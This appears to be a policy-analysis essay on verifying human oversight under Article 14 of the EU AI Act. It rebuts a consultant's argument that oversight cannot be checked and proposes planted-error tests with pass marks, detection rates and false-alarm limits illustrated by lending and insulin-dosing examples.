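In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, doubts that regulators can verify human oversight. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires a person able to override the system, and that the output doesn't show whether someone has this ability. A correctly decided loan looks the same whether the officer checked the score or just clicked "accept". The ability also fades as the system gets better. A regulator can see procedures, such as training records, but these are a poor guide to whether the person could step in. Bauer concludes that a regulator can verify the ability "no better than a client can".

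On this view, the only credible evidence is a promise to pay if the oversight fails, because a provider with weak oversight could not afford to promise a large sum. When failures are hard to prove, the sum has to exceed the client's loss. If a failure costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures, the provider must promise €20,000 for each proven failure. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that far above the loss, and most of the paper models when they would refuse.

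Bauer asserts the premise about verification without testing it. The premise holds for ordinary outputs but not for planted errors, because the tester knows those outputs are wrong and can see when an officer mistakenly accepts one. In the experiment Bauer uses as evidence, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Researchers could calculate that share only because they could tell which diagnoses were wrong.

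The claim that the ability fades is more plausible, given the evidence on rare errors and lost skills. But that is a reason to repeat the test every year and after major updates, since each result would be valid only for a limited time.

Tests with planted errors have limits that partly support Bauer. They can't include failures that nobody has imagined, and they show how people behave when they know someone may be testing them. A good result is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well overseers will do than to a forecast. A bad result is more conclusive, because trained officers who miss most planted errors under favourable conditions are unlikely to do better in everyday work.

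Bauer may also be right about what regulators will do. A notified body can demand a test, but no notified body reviews credit-scoring systems before they are sold. If market surveillance authorities ask only for training records, nobody will check whether overseers can understand the system and detect its failures.

Promises to pay are a weak substitute for point (a). In Bauer's model, the provider supplies the people who step in when the AI fails. But the credit officer works for the bank, so what the software company owed would depend on the work of people it doesn't employ. The payment also comes only after the harm, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the legal argument on which the larger promises depend.

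### What pass mark could the law support?

Article 14 sets no numerical threshold, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" makes it unlikely that one threshold could fit every system. An authority could still defend a minimum requirement that overseers detect failures better than they would by guessing. The HR and banking professionals who followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice would not meet this minimum for discriminatory advice, and a provider could hardly argue that they were "enabled" to detect it.

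Above that minimum, the required detection rate should depend on the harm caused by the errors overseers miss. Suppose a lender handles 500 applications a week and the system gets 5% of them wrong. If officers catch 80% of those 25 errors, five get through each week. That may be tolerable if applicants can appeal and the loans are small. Now suppose a hospital's system proposes 1,000 insulin doses a day and 1% are dangerous. If staff also catch 80% of those, two dangerous doses still reach patients every day, which no hospital should accept. The provider would need better oversight, a more accurate system or a hard limit on the dose.

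The false alarm rate needs its own limit, based on how many false alarms the deployer's staff can handle. At a rate of 10%, the lender's officers would wrongly reject about 48 sound outputs a week, and someone would have to reassess those applications by hand.

Comparing the system with other designs can also help. If a clearer screen would raise the hit rate from 60% to 85% at little cost, the provider will struggle to argue that the old screen is effective, even if 60% once seemed acceptable.

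For now, each provider has to choose its own pass marks. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always justify its approach in hindsight as the best possible one. A provider that records its pass marks and its reasons before the test at least can't tailor them to the results. It can still choose a low pass mark, but the authority can then challenge its reasons. If authorities published the pass marks they had accepted for each type of system, later providers would find it harder to set low ones.

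The 2026 amendment to Article 4 does not rule out pass marks for planted-error tests under Article 14, though some companies may argue that it does. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", and that limit applies to the Article 4 duty. A planted-error test assesses whether the system lets suitable, trained people notice its failures, so the group's result is the one that matters. If one officer finds only half the errors, that officer may need more training, but if most of the officers do, the provider has to look at the system's design.
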